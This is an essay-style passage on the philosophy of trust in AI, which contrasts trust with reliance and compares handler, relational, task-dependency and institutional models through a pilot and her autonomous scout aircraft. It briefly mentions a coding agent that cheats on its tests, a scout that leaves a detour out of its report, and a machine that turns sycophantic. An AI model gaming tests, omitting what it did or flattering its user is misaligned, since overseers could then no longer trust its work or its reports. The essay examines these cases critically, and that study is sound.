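The idea that betrayal separates trust from reliance goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. The article describes Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. They depended only on his habits, whereas someone who trusts another person depends on that person's goodwill.

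We can rely on someone and trust them at the same time. After someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers may keep buying there because they expect the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits. This is only reliance. If they also believe that he wants them to come to no harm, they trust him as well.

As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting that another person could show us ill will, or no goodwill, while not expecting it. Mayer's definition is similar in that it also involves being willing to be vulnerable. But Mayer treats benevolence as one possible reason for trust, while Baier makes goodwill part of what trust is. Much of the dispute about whether machines can be trusted comes from this difference.

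Baier saw that goodwill isn't enough to make someone trustworthy. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple may mean well, but the parents never left that decision to her. A scout that crossed a border to get its pilot a better picture would go wrong in a similar way. Goodwill may not be necessary either. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill from her.

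Other philosophers have kept the connection with betrayal but explained it differently. Karen Jones describes trust as an attitude of optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, and an expectation that the person will be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her point that this optimism restricts what we infer about how the other person is likely to act. If a pilot trusts her wingman and he is late, she will assume engine trouble, and it won't occur to her that he has deserted.

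For Richard Holton, to trust someone is to rely on her from what he called the participant stance, from which we praise people, blame them and hold them responsible. A driver may swear at a car that won't start, but she doesn't hold it responsible. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for both Holton and Baier about why reliance responds to practical reasons when trust doesn't. A commander can give the pilot an excellent reason to rely on a scout by ordering her to, but the order gives her no reason to trust the scout.

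Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone is to take him to have a commitment and to rely on him to meet it. Nguyen's illustration of betrayal fits this view well. A lecturer notices that a colleague walks past her door at five to twelve every day, and starts to use this as a signal to leave for class. If he doesn't appear one day, she has no complaint against him, but she would have one if he had promised to knock and didn't.

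Hawley also distinguished distrust from an absence of trust. In Durán and Pozzi's example, a patient neither trusts nor distrusts her doctor to repair her car. If machines can't make commitments, the pilot should likewise neither trust nor distrust her scout, since both attitudes would be equally confused. Hawley's account therefore doesn't support the claim that we should distrust AI.

The premise that machines lack goodwill and commitment is the one that could become false as technology changes. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones says that machinery can only be relied on, but adds that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She also interprets "will" broadly enough to include firms and governments. Her view would allow trust in a machine that had a will of its own, but leaves open whether any machine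 does.

### Ryan's case against trustworthy AI

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI. The group wanted people to be able to trust the technology, the organisations behind it and the wider social and technical system in which people use it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) accepts that people can trust organisations but argues that the technology can't be an object of trust.

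Ryan considers three kinds of account of trust. A rational account defines trust as predicting that someone will do what we want, whatever her motive. AI meets this condition, but Ryan says the account describes reliance rather than trust. An affective account, such as Baier's or Jones's, requires the trustee to act out of goodwill and be moved by our trust. AI fails because it can't feel anything, so nothing it does matters to it. A normative account requires the trustee to understand what we expect of her, be free to refuse if doing it would be wrong, and be open to blame if she lets us down. AI fails here too, because we can't hold it responsible.

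Ryan's argument depends on whether he can dismiss the rational account. He uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can rely on him, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. According to Ryan, a rational account implies that they do, since it is based only on his past behavior.

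A sensible prediction would use more than past behaviour, though. An employee who knows that her boss treats her well only to avoid legal sanctions will expect him to stop if the law changes, or if he is sure that nobody will find out. But even a good prediction may not be enough for trust. If the sanctions were certain and permanent, she would know that he would always treat her well, but she might still not trust him, because he has no respect for her.

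So the example does support Baier in showing that respect is missing, but its absence makes no difference to anything the employer will do. Respect matters very much between people. The pilot has less reason to care whether her scout respects her, as long as it would warn her about a missile with or without a radio link.

Ryan's other example comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines telling the robot chauffeur of an autonomous car to drive through a red light to get his wife to hospital. The robot refuses because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down but thinks it would be unfair to say that the robot betrayed him, since its program left it no alternative. The example is a weak test because a human chauffeur who refused wouldn't clearly have betrayed him either, and might just be a careful driver. A better test would be a robot that agreed to go to the hospital and then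 drove somewhere else.

Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and describes any emotion they display as a pre-defined, programmed response. This description fits current language models badly, because they do many kinds of work and learn their responses from data. That doesn't show that they feel anything, and his conclusion could still be right about them.

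Even if it is, the choice between trust and reliance leaves out the important difference between relying on something with doubt and relying on it with confidence. Neither scout cared about the pilot, but she once relied on one she doubted and had confidence in the better one. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, describes a predictive sense of trust that fits her confidence. We trust ice in this sense when we rely on it to hold our weight and believe that it will, and if it breaks, we can be disappointed but not betrayed.

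Most experiments on trust in machines are about something close to predictive trust, so Ryan's argument does not undermine their results. He would object only if someone took those results to show that people have the same relationship with a machine as with a friend.

### Interests instead of goodwill

The political scientist Russell Hardin offered an account of trust that doesn't depend on goodwill. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that we trust people when we think it is in their interest to take our interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, since the trustee's interests contain ours. A mechanic who hopes a customer will keep coming back has a reason to repair her brakes properly, even if he doesn't like her.

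The premise about betrayal assumes that only goodwill or commitment can ground trust, and this account denies that. It has some appeal as an account of trust between people, because it explains why we trust a local garage more than one beside a motorway that we will never see again. Baier would reply that a customer who depends only on the mechanic's wish for more business is relying on him rather than trusting him.

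Hardin's account of trust fits machines poorly. It requires the trustee to attend to our interests because they are ours and because the trustee wants to keep dealing with us. The scout aircraft doesn't want to go on working with the pilot, and it loses nothing if she asks for a different aircraft. Even if its goals count as interests, and include hers because its software gives weight to her safe return, that overlap isn't enough. The manufacturer fits the account much better, since it hopes that the air force will renew its contract.

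### Trust without questions

Nguyen denies that betrayal requires goodwill or commitment. He describes a form of trust in which we stop questioning whether something will do its job, and he thinks we can trust a rope or the ground in this way. He quotes a trail-running manual that tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. Runners will still have to step on some of them, so the advice is to keep checking them, not to stop relying on them.

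This kind of trust is a disposition, so it can survive an occasional doubt. It also differs from having good evidence. A beginning climber may know that modern ropes practically never break and still be too worried to climb well. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor point, until falling bores them and they stop thinking about the rope.

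Nguyen explains betrayal by comparing such objects with parts of ourselves. People feel betrayed when their memory fails or their hands shake, even though no promise was broken. They had built these things into the way they think and act, and the failure alienates them from something that seemed to be part of them. The same goes for tools. We are annoyed if a shelf collapses, but we react more sharply if a car's steering fails, because the car had become an extension of what we do. Nguyen adds that people can fail to meet a commitment without causing a sense of betrayal. If his university's payroll staff forgot to process his salary, he might be furious, but he wouldn't feel betrayed.

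Someone who accepts the original argument can answer that Nguyen has changed the meaning of "betrayal". Nguyen partly concedes this, since he calls the feeling of alienation a type of betrayal "or at least close neighbor" and says that he isn't trying to make objects open to moral criticism. They can then restate the premise to say that only something with goodwill or commitments can betray us *morally*. That seems true, and Nguyen could agree with it, because he offers his account as one form of trust alongside the kind we have in people. But he shows that we can do more than merely rely on something without trusting it as we trust a person.

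His account also fits the finding that the pasteuriser operators monitored the pump less as their trust in it grew, which is roughly what it means to stop questioning it. But the account describes trust without explaining when the pilot should trust the scout. Practice falls are so alike that each is good evidence about the next, whereas a scout that chooses its own route may meet something new on every flight. After forty good missions, the pilot could stop questioning the scout before she has enough evidence to justify doing so.

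### Obligations that come from functions

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) try to explain how a machine can be trustworthy without treating it as a person. They claim that earlier philosophical accounts can't make proper sense of trustworthy AI. They argue that a trustee is trustworthy about a task if it has an obligation to do it and a strong enough disposition to meet that obligation, and that a machine's obligations come from its functions.

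They use two kinds of function. A design function is what the makers built the machine to do. An etiological function is the effect that explains why something exists in its present form. Hearts, for example, exist because they pump blood. A neural network that detects tumours can acquire an etiological function in training, because training keeps the changes that improve detection. A machine should also follow whatever norms help it to fulfil its function. A scout whose function is to find and report missile batteries would therefore have an obligation to report truthfully, because false reports defeat that purpose.

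If Simion and Kelp say that a machine betrays us when it fails to meet an obligation, they must deny that betrayal requires goodwill or commitment. That is hard to believe, since a heart that stops pumping has failed in its function but hasn't betrayed anyone. They do better to deny that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, though their account may then seem to be about reliability. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, see this as a general dilemma: accounts of trustworthy AI either apply only to full agents or amount to accounts of reliability.

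The collapse isn't complete in this case. A scout that misses every vehicle under trees is perfectly consistent, and we need to know its function before we can call that a failure. Obligations provide the standard, but they don't ensure that it suits the person who trusts. Simion and Kelp could correctly say that the insurer's software is trustworthy about keeping payouts low but not about paying fair claims, and the same is true of a human claims adjuster. The claimant still has to find out whose purposes the function serves.

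Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks the account works elegantly for systems that diagnose cancer, whose function is to represent something correctly, but doubts that it extends easily to machines with other kinds of function. If he is right, the account might cover the scout when it reports what is in a valley, but not when it decides how to fly there.

Learned behaviour raises another difficulty, because a machine's design function and its etiological function can conflict. The coding agent that cheats on its tests does so because its training rewarded passing them by any means. Its design function is to write working code, but training also selected for cheating, so cheating is arguably an etiological function. Anyone who derives obligations from functions has to say which function takes priority, or the cheating might count as something the agent ought to do.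 The natural choice is the design function, which makes the machine's obligations depend on what its makers wanted. Kelp and Simion have since published a reply to Carter and three other critics.

### Trust in the people behind the machine

Another response is to accept the whole argument and reinterpret what people say. On this view, someone who says she trusts her scout trusts the people who designed, tested and maintain it, and they are capable of goodwill and commitment. Durán and Pozzi attribute a view of this kind to Margit Sutrop. Nguyen describes a similar one from Sanford Goldberg, on which we feel betrayed by the company that made a phone when the phone fails.

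Ryan defends the distinction between trust and reliance with the example of eBay. A buyer relies on the website and its recommendation algorithms to work, and trusts the company and its staff not to let anyone cheat her. He thinks only the company or its staff can break her trust, however autonomous the algorithms are.

Nguyen objects that makers often don't understand or control what their machine-learning systems do, so confidence in the makers doesn't settle what we should think of the system. Nguyen also points out that a climber who wonders about an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, not what its manufacturer intended. The pilot could likewise prefer one of two scouts from the same factory because the other has behaved oddly since a hard landing.

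Ryan could say that she trusts the manufacturer equally in both cases and relies on one aircraft more. That description is coherent, and it shows that she needs a judgement about the machine as well as trust in people. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) likewise defines trustworthy AI as requiring both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it.

Philip Nickel's account, as Durán and Pozzi summarise it, falls between these views. We show trust in an AI system by giving it discretionary authority, which means leaving some decisions to it. We have expectations about what the system ought to do, but its designers must answer for them. This account suits the scout well, because the pilot can say that the scout should have reported the battery, and the air force knows to question the designers.

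### Whether a machine can make a commitment

One could also argue that machines can make commitments. Durán and Pozzi describe several accounts that credit AI systems with minimal agency, and some that credit them with normative commitments. The idea is easier to take seriously now that a coding agent can accept a job and write that it will leave the customer database alone.

Jones wrote in 2012 that a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to do what they are counting on her to do. Unlike an altimeter, a language model may behave differently when a user tells it that she is depending on it, because her words become part of its input. But a change in behaviour doesn't show that the model treats her dependence as a reason. If it did, it should check its work more carefully when she depends on it and be readier to tell her something unwelcome. A model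 that only becomes more agreeable is responding to her wish for approval. Researchers could test which of these happens.

Even a model that passed might not count as committed, because someone who makes a commitment can be held to account for breaking it. If the coding agent deletes the database, the user can complain and the agent can apologise, but it may then start its next job with no record of either. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, argues more generally that trust has a specific function that is absent between people and AI. When we tell a friend that we trust him with a secret, for example, we put him under an obligation that he can feel, accept or refuse. For now, the premise that machines can't make commitments seems to hold for commitment in this full sense, though less obviously than it did for a pump.

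### Nothing to lose

A separate objection concerns vulnerability and would apply even if betrayal had nothing to do with trust. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* argues that engineers tend to replace vulnerability with risk or uncertainty, which are easier to express as probabilities. This leaves out the personal consequences that a machine's failure has for its human teammate. It also leaves out the harm of the worry or insecurity she may feel even while the machine is working perfectly.

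The machine has no such stake. It may compute a reward, but reward and punishment don't affect it as they affect a person. The paper says that even an imbalance of vulnerability between partners is generally enough to undermine trust. It concludes that judgement should stay with people, because only they can be hurt.

The objection shows that trust between a person and a machine can't be mutual, but teams may not need mutual trust. In *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates*, Bocklisch and Huchler (2023) examined five proposed features of human-machine teams and judged mutual trust and benevolence not applicable to manufacturing. They kept complementary skills, shared knowledge and goals, and limited autonomy for the machine, and expected workers' trust to follow if these were done well.

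The objection doesn't show that one-way trust is a mistake. Baier's definition requires the trustor to be vulnerable but doesn't require the trustee to have anything to lose. Believers trust a God who can't be harmed, and they don't seem to be misusing the word, whether or not their trust is justified.

This objection is also in tension with the argument from betrayal. A human wingman who abandoned the pilot would face a court martial, but the scout wouldn't, so there is one less reason to expect it to behave well. But someone who behaves well because he fears punishment is like Potter's sexist employer, whose staff rely on him without trusting him. A critic who accepts that example can't also say that machines are unfit for trust because punishment doesn't deter them. If punishment doesn't deter the scout, the pilot loses a reason to rely on it rather than to trust it.

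The usual reply is that sanctions apply to the developers and operators, who can lose money, careers and in some cases their liberty. These sanctions have to work earlier than those on a wingman, who may think of the court martial at the moment he is tempted to turn back. They have to change how the manufacturer builds and tests the aircraft before it flies.

How well this works depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that a manufacturer could spend $10 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a fatal failure from 2% to 1%. If it would certainly have to pay a penalty F after a failure, the safeguard saves it 0.01F on average, so it is worth buying for purely financial reasons only if F is more than $1 billion. If investigators would trace the failure to the manufacturer only half the time, F has to be more than $2 billion. A small company would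 go bankrupt long before it paid that much, so the last part of the threat means nothing to it. (The figures are invented, and a decent company might buy the safeguard anyway.)

Some people think sanctions on developers are unfair when a machine learns and acts in ways nobody could foresee. Ryan discusses one such argument, by Andreas Matthias, that no one has enough control over these machines to take responsibility for them. Ryan answers that companies already have to make sure their products don't harm people, and that a company that can't predict how its product will behave has a reason to be cautious about selling it. This seems right as a matter of policy. The threat of sanctions gives a developer who can't fix a problem a good motive not to release the machine, which protects the pilot as well as a fix would, though the threat does less to protect her once the machine is in the air.

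### What depends on the word

Some of the dispute is about how to use the word "trust". Viehoff (2023) points out that the leading philosophical accounts start from trust between people, while AI researchers commonly speak of trusting artificial agents. *Keep Trusting* proposes treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. Even if everyone agreed to that, the pilot would need the same evidence to decide whether to send her scout.

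Ryan thinks that calling AI trustworthy does harm because it moves responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. He notes that if car makers could blame crashes on the decisions of the car's AI, they probably would, and they could then release new models faster and less safely.

But we can call a machine trustworthy and still hold its makers responsible, just as we can call a bridge trustworthy and still sue the engineers if it falls. As Ryan mentions, the European guidelines he criticises ask for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability for AI systems. Talk of "reliance" can also shift blame, since a company may say that the customer chose to rely on its product and should have checked the results.

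Ryan offers no evidence about how the word "trust" affects people's judgements. Other labels can make people more willing to judge a machine morally, as "AI agent" did in the experiment on a military strike, but whether they then blame its makers less is a separate question. Researchers could examine it by giving people accident reports that differ only in whether they say the machine was "trusted" or "relied on", and asking who should pay.

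The distinction between trust and reliance matters more clearly in practice after a failure. A pilot whose wingman abandons her can reasonably demand an apology, and perhaps forgive him. If her autonomous scout leaves her, she should want to know what caused it, whether the other scouts have the same fault, and who approved the aircraft for that mission.

A pilot has to ask about her scout's integrity even if she is convinced that it can't betray her. Integrity can mean four things for a machine, and all four affect whether she should rely on the scout, though none requires it to care about anyone.

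## Models of machine trust that do not copy trust between equals

If a scout aircraft can't betray its pilot, a model of trust that isn't drawn from relationships between spouses or coworkers may serve her better. Researchers have based such models on dog handling, how partners respond to each other, how a job is divided, and the institutions that vouch for things we can't check ourselves.

The models are easiest to tell apart when something odd happens. Suppose that on its forty-first mission, the scout turns east halfway up a valley and disappears behind a ridge. Four minutes later it comes back, finishes its search and reports that the valley is clear, without mentioning the detour. The pilot is due to fly into the valley in twenty minutes.

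### Handlers and dogs

Wood argues that people who work with opaque autonomous systems in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers rather than users. A soldier can't see into the mind of his combat assault dog, and the dog may act against his wishes. But he trusts it with dangerous work because they have trained together and he has learned when it is likely to misbehave.

On this model, trust comes from familiarity more than from transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about animal behavior. Wood sees the same familiarity in a tank commander who senses that something is wrong with his vehicle before he can say what. The commander relies on long experience, much of which he couldn't put into words.

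Wood therefore wants handlers to take part from the start, while engineers train the system, so that they know what data it learned from and which mistakes it made. He also encourages them to try to trick or break it. The details of training affect how a system carries out an order. A retriever trained for hunting and a guide dog will both fetch a ball, but the retriever bolts after it while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. After a mission, the handler should help the technicians look for faults and have a say in any retraining. An air force that simply buys a finished system is like someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey at once.

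Wood prefers the comparison with dogs to two others in the military literature. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who also act unpredictably under someone else's command. He objects that this brings in the moral and legal wrongs of sending children to war. Terrified children are also less predictable than any system an army could lawfully use. The other comparison is with the centaur, half man and half horse. Wood grants that it has helped people design better teams, but a centaur is one creature, and its human half is always present. A scout behind a ridge runs its own processes with nobody directing them. We also trust an extension of ourselves differently from something that works beside us, which is a reason for the pilot not to treat her scout as a climber treats a familiar rope.

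The pilot who handles the scout is responsible when it fails, much as a dog handler is responsible for the decision to take off the muzzle. Officers can order her to carry out a task with the scout, but she must judge whether sending it is safe and lawful, and hold it back if it isn't. Wood thinks this closes the "responsibility gap" that people worry autonomous weapons create, because a particular person always had the job of preventing the harm.

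He admits that the analogy fails in several places:

- One dog's mistake stays with that dog, but networked aircraft can share a fault, so a single error may spread through a fleet.
- Dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy. Software goes wrong through programming errors, jamming or poisoned training data, and its mistakes more often point to a wider defect. The handler has to learn different warning signs.
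- A dog can be sincere with its handler, while it is unclear how an AI could be.
- Attachment to a machine can defeat its purpose. Wood repeats a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot that was there to spare people such risks.

For the last problem, he suggests pairing each handler with a program and loading it into whichever aircraft is available. The handler could then sacrifice the aircraft without losing the program she knows.

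The model is most vulnerable to software updates. A dog doesn't change overnight, but an update can change a scout, and the pilot's feel for how it used to behave may then mislead her. Wood's handlers would be present for retraining, which helps if retraining is occasional and happens on their own base. It helps much less if the manufacturer updates every scout each month.

People can also gain confidence from familiarity faster than they gain knowledge. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners who trust their animals don't necessarily predict them well, and that some technical knowledge is needed too. After forty flights without a failure, a pilot may feel she knows the aircraft well, but that record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7% per flight. It also seems harsh to blame the pilot for a fault in the training data that she couldn't have sensed however long she spent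 with the aircraft.

### Responsivity

In 2021 Erin Chiou and John Lee, who had co-written the influential 2004 review of trust in automation, proposed a relational view of trust. They thought researchers had focused too much on calibration. As the National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) describes their view, trust evolves through repeated exchanges between a person and a machine and the results of those exchanges. It depends especially on responsivity, meaning how well the machine adapts to the person and the situation.

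Suppose the pilot tells her scout that she is worried about the trees at the north end of the valley. A responsive scout slows down there and marks the patches it can't see into. An unresponsive scout with equally good cameras keeps reporting as before. This difference affects whether she can work with the aircraft when the plan changes, though it would not appear in a table of error rates.

A numerical example illustrates Chiou and John Lee's doubts about calibration. Suppose the pilot and the scout's software each judge whether ten valleys are safe, and each gets eight right. If they are wrong about the same two, she will be right eight times whichever judgement she follows, so calibrating her trust makes no difference. If they are wrong about different valleys, she could in principle be right all ten times by knowing when to follow the software. Calibration helps only when people and machines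 have different weaknesses. It can even make sense to rely on software that is worse than she is, if that frees her to watch for enemy aircraft.

They use "situation structures" to find out what trust has to achieve in a given case. These are small tables, often two by two, that list each partner's choices and what each partner gets from every combination. If the pilot and the scout only have to arrive at the same valley at the same time, both gain by matching and neither gives anything up. This is coordination, which is mostly a matter of timing. Cooperation is harder because one partner has to give up something for the team. Say the software earns a point for each square kilometre it covers, and taking a second look at a suspicious barn would lose it one point but gain the pilot five. The team would gain four points overall, but software that counts only coverage won't take the second look.

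Psychologists call a situation in which one partner must give something up for the other a strain test, and a partner who passes it usually earns more trust. A scout that breaks off its search to look at a barn again at its pilot's request would seem to pass. Even if the scout gives up nothing it cares about, the pilot learns that its software gives weight to her request when granting it interrupts the search.

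The relational view has less to offer on responsibility. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee consider it important to trace a machine's decisions back to the people who oversee it, but they add responsivity to such arrangements without saying who should answer when it fails. They think complete control is impossible in open environments, so the pilot can't be expected to have prevented everything, which leaves open who should have prevented a given failure.

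They also acknowledge the criticism that the relational view is too abstract to test, and that nobody had an instrument for measuring responsivity. Their project team therefore listed 15 issues that affect an operator's trust in a machine and grouped them under five criteria. The machine should have the resources for its job and report in time when it lacks them. It should anticipate its partner's needs, including when she has missed a signal. The division of work should be clear, the machine should follow changes in its surroundings, and it should put shared goals first. The team searched the literature, found 2,981 titles and selected 315 for full review. So far, it has found support for every criterion and no gaps. But the team wrote the criteria before it searched, and it had not yet run the planned study to test them on people.

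On the last criterion, Chiou and Lee say that a machine should give priority to shared goals, such as the commander's, even when they conflict with the goals of the person it is working with. Awkwardly, the scout that kept quiet about a missile battery to protect a larger force could therefore score well on this criterion.

Leaving out this criterion would create the opposite problem, because a machine that adapted only to its partner might become sycophantic, and the partner's trust would grow whether or not the machine's reports were true. This is probably the most serious difficulty for the relational view. Responsiveness is some evidence of trustworthiness in people, partly because it takes attention, but a machine can produce it easily.

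### Who depends on whom

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw base their approach on interdependence in the work. In their approach, asking whether the pilot trusts her scout is too vague, because trust has to be worked out for each way one depends on the other. She depends on the scout for some parts of the mission and not for others, and it depends on her too, for instance to tell it where friendly troops are.

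The National Academies take directability, one of their main ideas, from Johnson and Bradshaw. Directability is the ability to influence what others do and to be influenced by them. Their committee recommends studying it alongside transparency. Transparency can show a pilot that a scout has gone off course, but this is of limited use if the pilot can't call the scout back.

An analysis of the scouting mission along these lines might begin as follows.

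| What the pilot depends on the scout to do | What she can observe | What she can do if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search the whole valley | Its track, while the link holds | Send it back over the gap |
| Recognise vehicles | The original photographs | Look at them herself |
| Discard only unimportant pictures | Nothing, unless it stores them | Ask for every picture of one area |
| Turn back if the link fails | Nothing | Set a rule before take-off |

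Each row requires different evidence for trust. She needs test results on how well the scout recognises vehicles, but she can check coverage by looking at the track. She is most at risk in the bottom row, where she can neither see what happens nor correct it, so she needs the strongest evidence beforehand there. She might also redesign the job so that the scout stores the pictures it discards, which would mean she no longer had to trust its judgement about them so completely.

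This model makes responsibility easier to trace. If the scout misses part of the valley and the pilot had the track in front of her, the failure is partly hers. She can hardly be held responsible for what the software discarded if the designers gave her no way to see it. Someone still has to decide how much blame to assign to each part, because a table of tasks doesn't show that.

The analysis by task also covers only the dependencies that somebody thought of. The detour wasn't one of the tasks, and an autonomous system is useful largely because it can do things that nobody listed in advance. The rows also aren't independent. The pilot may think she has checked the scout's coverage, but if the track comes from the scout's own navigation system, she is relying on the scout to report honestly on itself. A general doubt about its integrity would affect every row, and could easily be missed when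 each task is analysed separately.

### Who vouches for the machine

Most of us board airliners without knowing the crew or understanding the engines, and we may have to trust autonomous aircraft in a similar way. Devitt gives the example of a ScanEagle, a small uncrewed aircraft, mapping a coastline with sensors for many wavelengths of light. An operator might be able to confirm that the aircraft is in the right place and the sensors are working, but have no idea whether the map is any good.

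This is a problem for anyone who thinks trust requires reasons. David Hume held that we are justified in believing what someone tells us only if we have observed that person's record of telling the truth, and nobody has observed every part of a ScanEagle. Devitt responds by applying Hume's test to those who vouch for the aircraft. If the pilot knows that the regulator, the company and the staff have usually been right about such machines, she can infer that they are probably right about this one. She can also pass her trust on to colleagues who trust her, so that they don't each have to establish it for themselves.

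Devitt lists four groups that can support this inference: regulators, makers, operating teams and "environmental conditions conducive to operational success". Including conditions is sensible, even though they are not a group, because a system approved to fly over desert may not be reliable over forest.

Purves and colleagues offer a more exacting institutional account. They treat an AI as a complex system spread through an organisation, and say that it is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts about the decision, and gives the public evidence of both. They intend the second condition to escape their dilemma between full agency and mere reliability.

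The account covers only decisions about whether someone qualifies for some good or bad treatment, so it fits the insurer's software well. A claimant could ask whether the software assesses claims competently, whether it considers facts that should matter, such as an illness that delayed her paperwork, and whether the insurer has published evidence that it does. The account wouldn't apply to a scout choosing its route. It might apply if the scout's software decided whether a person on the ground was a legitimate target, though much of the evidence would then be secret.

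For spacecraft, a partnership of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has tried to turn institutional trust into a procedure by drawing up a set of readiness levels. Engineers already rate the maturity of a technology from 1 to 9. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) adds a separate scale from 1 to 9 for trust, because autonomy means handing over authority that used to belong to a person.

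| Trust level | Who judges the system | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Its designer | As a concept, then performing its task |
| 3–4 | A tester | In tests, then in several kinds of task, including some that could cause errors |
| 5–7 | An operator | In simulation, then a relevant environment, then real operations |
| 8 | An operator | In several kinds of task, including some known to cause errors |
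| 9 | The whole community of operators | The same |

From level 2 upwards, the judges have to find the system's performance understandable as well as acceptable. People are overconfident in a system with high trust and low technical readiness, and they probably underuse one with low trust and high technical readiness.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scales with software that learns to dock one satellite with another. At one stage, the real satellite practises in orbit with a partner simulated on a computer on the ground, so they can't collide. Engineers can also fly two real satellites 50 kilometres apart while the software treats them as one kilometre apart. Later, the software works out each step of a real approach and asks an operator for permission before taking it. NASA built confidence in a similar way with AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for its Mars rovers to study. Operators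 let it do more and more of the planning before they allowed it to act on its choices.

Institutions can collect far more evidence than a handler can. If thirty scouts run the same software and each has flown forty missions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls from about 7%, based on one scout's flights, to 0.25%, based on the fleet's 1,200. This assumes that the flights are independent and resemble the next one. Wood counts networking among the dangers that dogs don't pose, but shared software also means that what one pilot learns about her scout may apply to all of them.

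In the institutional model, the manufacturer is responsible for the design, the regulator for the limits it approved, and the squadron for maintenance and operation. This division lets each of them fix its own part, but also lets each blame the others.

A worse problem is that when an institution is wrong, so is everyone who relies on it. The Patriot crew that shot down a friendly jet was acting much as the army had trained it to. A single handler with bad instincts would have done less damage. Devitt adds that her argument is weak for systems that change fast, because a company's good record may be little evidence about a radically new machine. She thinks people would then have to ask what best explains the evidence they have, not just assume the record will continue.

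The top of the readiness scale has a related weakness. At level 9, all operators accept and understand the system, so the rating depends on the operators as well as the system. They can all be wrong, and one stubborn operator could keep an excellent system at level 8. Hobbs and colleagues call the levels a starting point for discussion. They might borrow a rule from a machine-learning scale they review, which returns a deployed system to level 7 after any change. Their trust levels have no such rule, so a scout could stay at level 9 after a major update.

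### One unexplained turn

The pilot now has less than twenty minutes to decide what the detour means, and may be tempted to give up on the scout altogether. Hobbs and colleagues mention a pilot who said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn an automated system off and lose its benefits.

As a handler, she would ask whether the turn was typical of the scout. If it often swung wide in training to photograph a steep slope from the far side, she could fly. If the turn felt wrong, she should stay out of the valley even if she couldn't say why, and she would be the one to answer for the decision.

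On the relational view, the scout's detour matters less than what happens next. She should ask the scout what it was doing and send it back for another look. The National Academies committee warns that people may distrust an AI that is performing well because it is acting on information they don't have. The scout, for example, may have received a warning about a radar behind the ridge. If it answers clearly and returns promptly, she could trust it more than before. But a responsive scout would have told her about the detour without being asked.

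Under Johnson and Bradshaw's approach, she would check the tasks that the turn could have affected. She can lay the track over the map of the valley. If there is a gap, she shouldn't fly, even if the turn is familiar or the explanation is plausible. If there is no gap, the detour may have delayed her by only four minutes. She would still want to look at a few photographs, because a fault that made the scout turn might also have affected its cameras.

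The institutional advice is to check whether the manoeuvre was within the scout's approved limits, report it, and find out whether other squadrons have seen the same thing. If three more scouts turned east at the same moment, jamming is a much more likely cause than a quirk of her own scout, and she could not have learned that from working with her own aircraft, however long she had done so. The full answer may take weeks. Until then, she should treat a manoeuvre outside the approved limits as a reason not to rely on the scout's report.

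These recommendations conflict in some cases. A turn that the pilot has seen a dozen times reassures her as a handler, but if nobody ever approved it, a regulator should grow more worried as it recurs. A scout that explains its actions promptly and sensibly does well on the relational view, but its explanation doesn't make up for a gap in the search. If the radio link has failed, the pilot can't question or redirect the scout, and has only her experience and whatever the institution established before take-off.

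With so little time, the track is the best place to start, because it bears directly on whether the valley is safe and she can read it without knowing why the scout turned. If it shows a gap, or if the photographs look wrong, she can send the scout back. She can also wait if something just feels off, since waiting has little downside here, but she shouldn't let a feeling that all is well outweigh a gap. She should report the turn afterwards even if everything was fine, since another pilot's scout may soon do the same with less time to spare.

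### Theories of their own

All four models come from other fields, such as dog handling and aviation regulation. In 2023 Nathan McNeese, who had worked on the experiment that presented a human pilot as software, proposed with other colleagues that human-autonomy teams need their own theories.

Models that do not copy trust between equals would be useful because a robotic scout can have the same fault as thirty others, change overnight and keep a perfect log of its partner's behaviour. No human or animal teammate does all of these things. Existing models also tend to cover too few partners. The National Academies note that the relational model describes one person and one machine, and doesn't address trust in groups of three or more or how distrust might spread through a network by reputation. They add that most research assumes a shared goal, although different units' goals may diverge in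 a fast-moving conflict.

But this is a proposal about research, and a pilot can't yet use it to decide how to form trust or whom to blame when that trust fails. The evidence would have to come from studies of mixed teams, preferably over months and with real machines. Researchers would then have to explain how responsibility is divided in such teams, and the answer might depend more on local law than on psychology.

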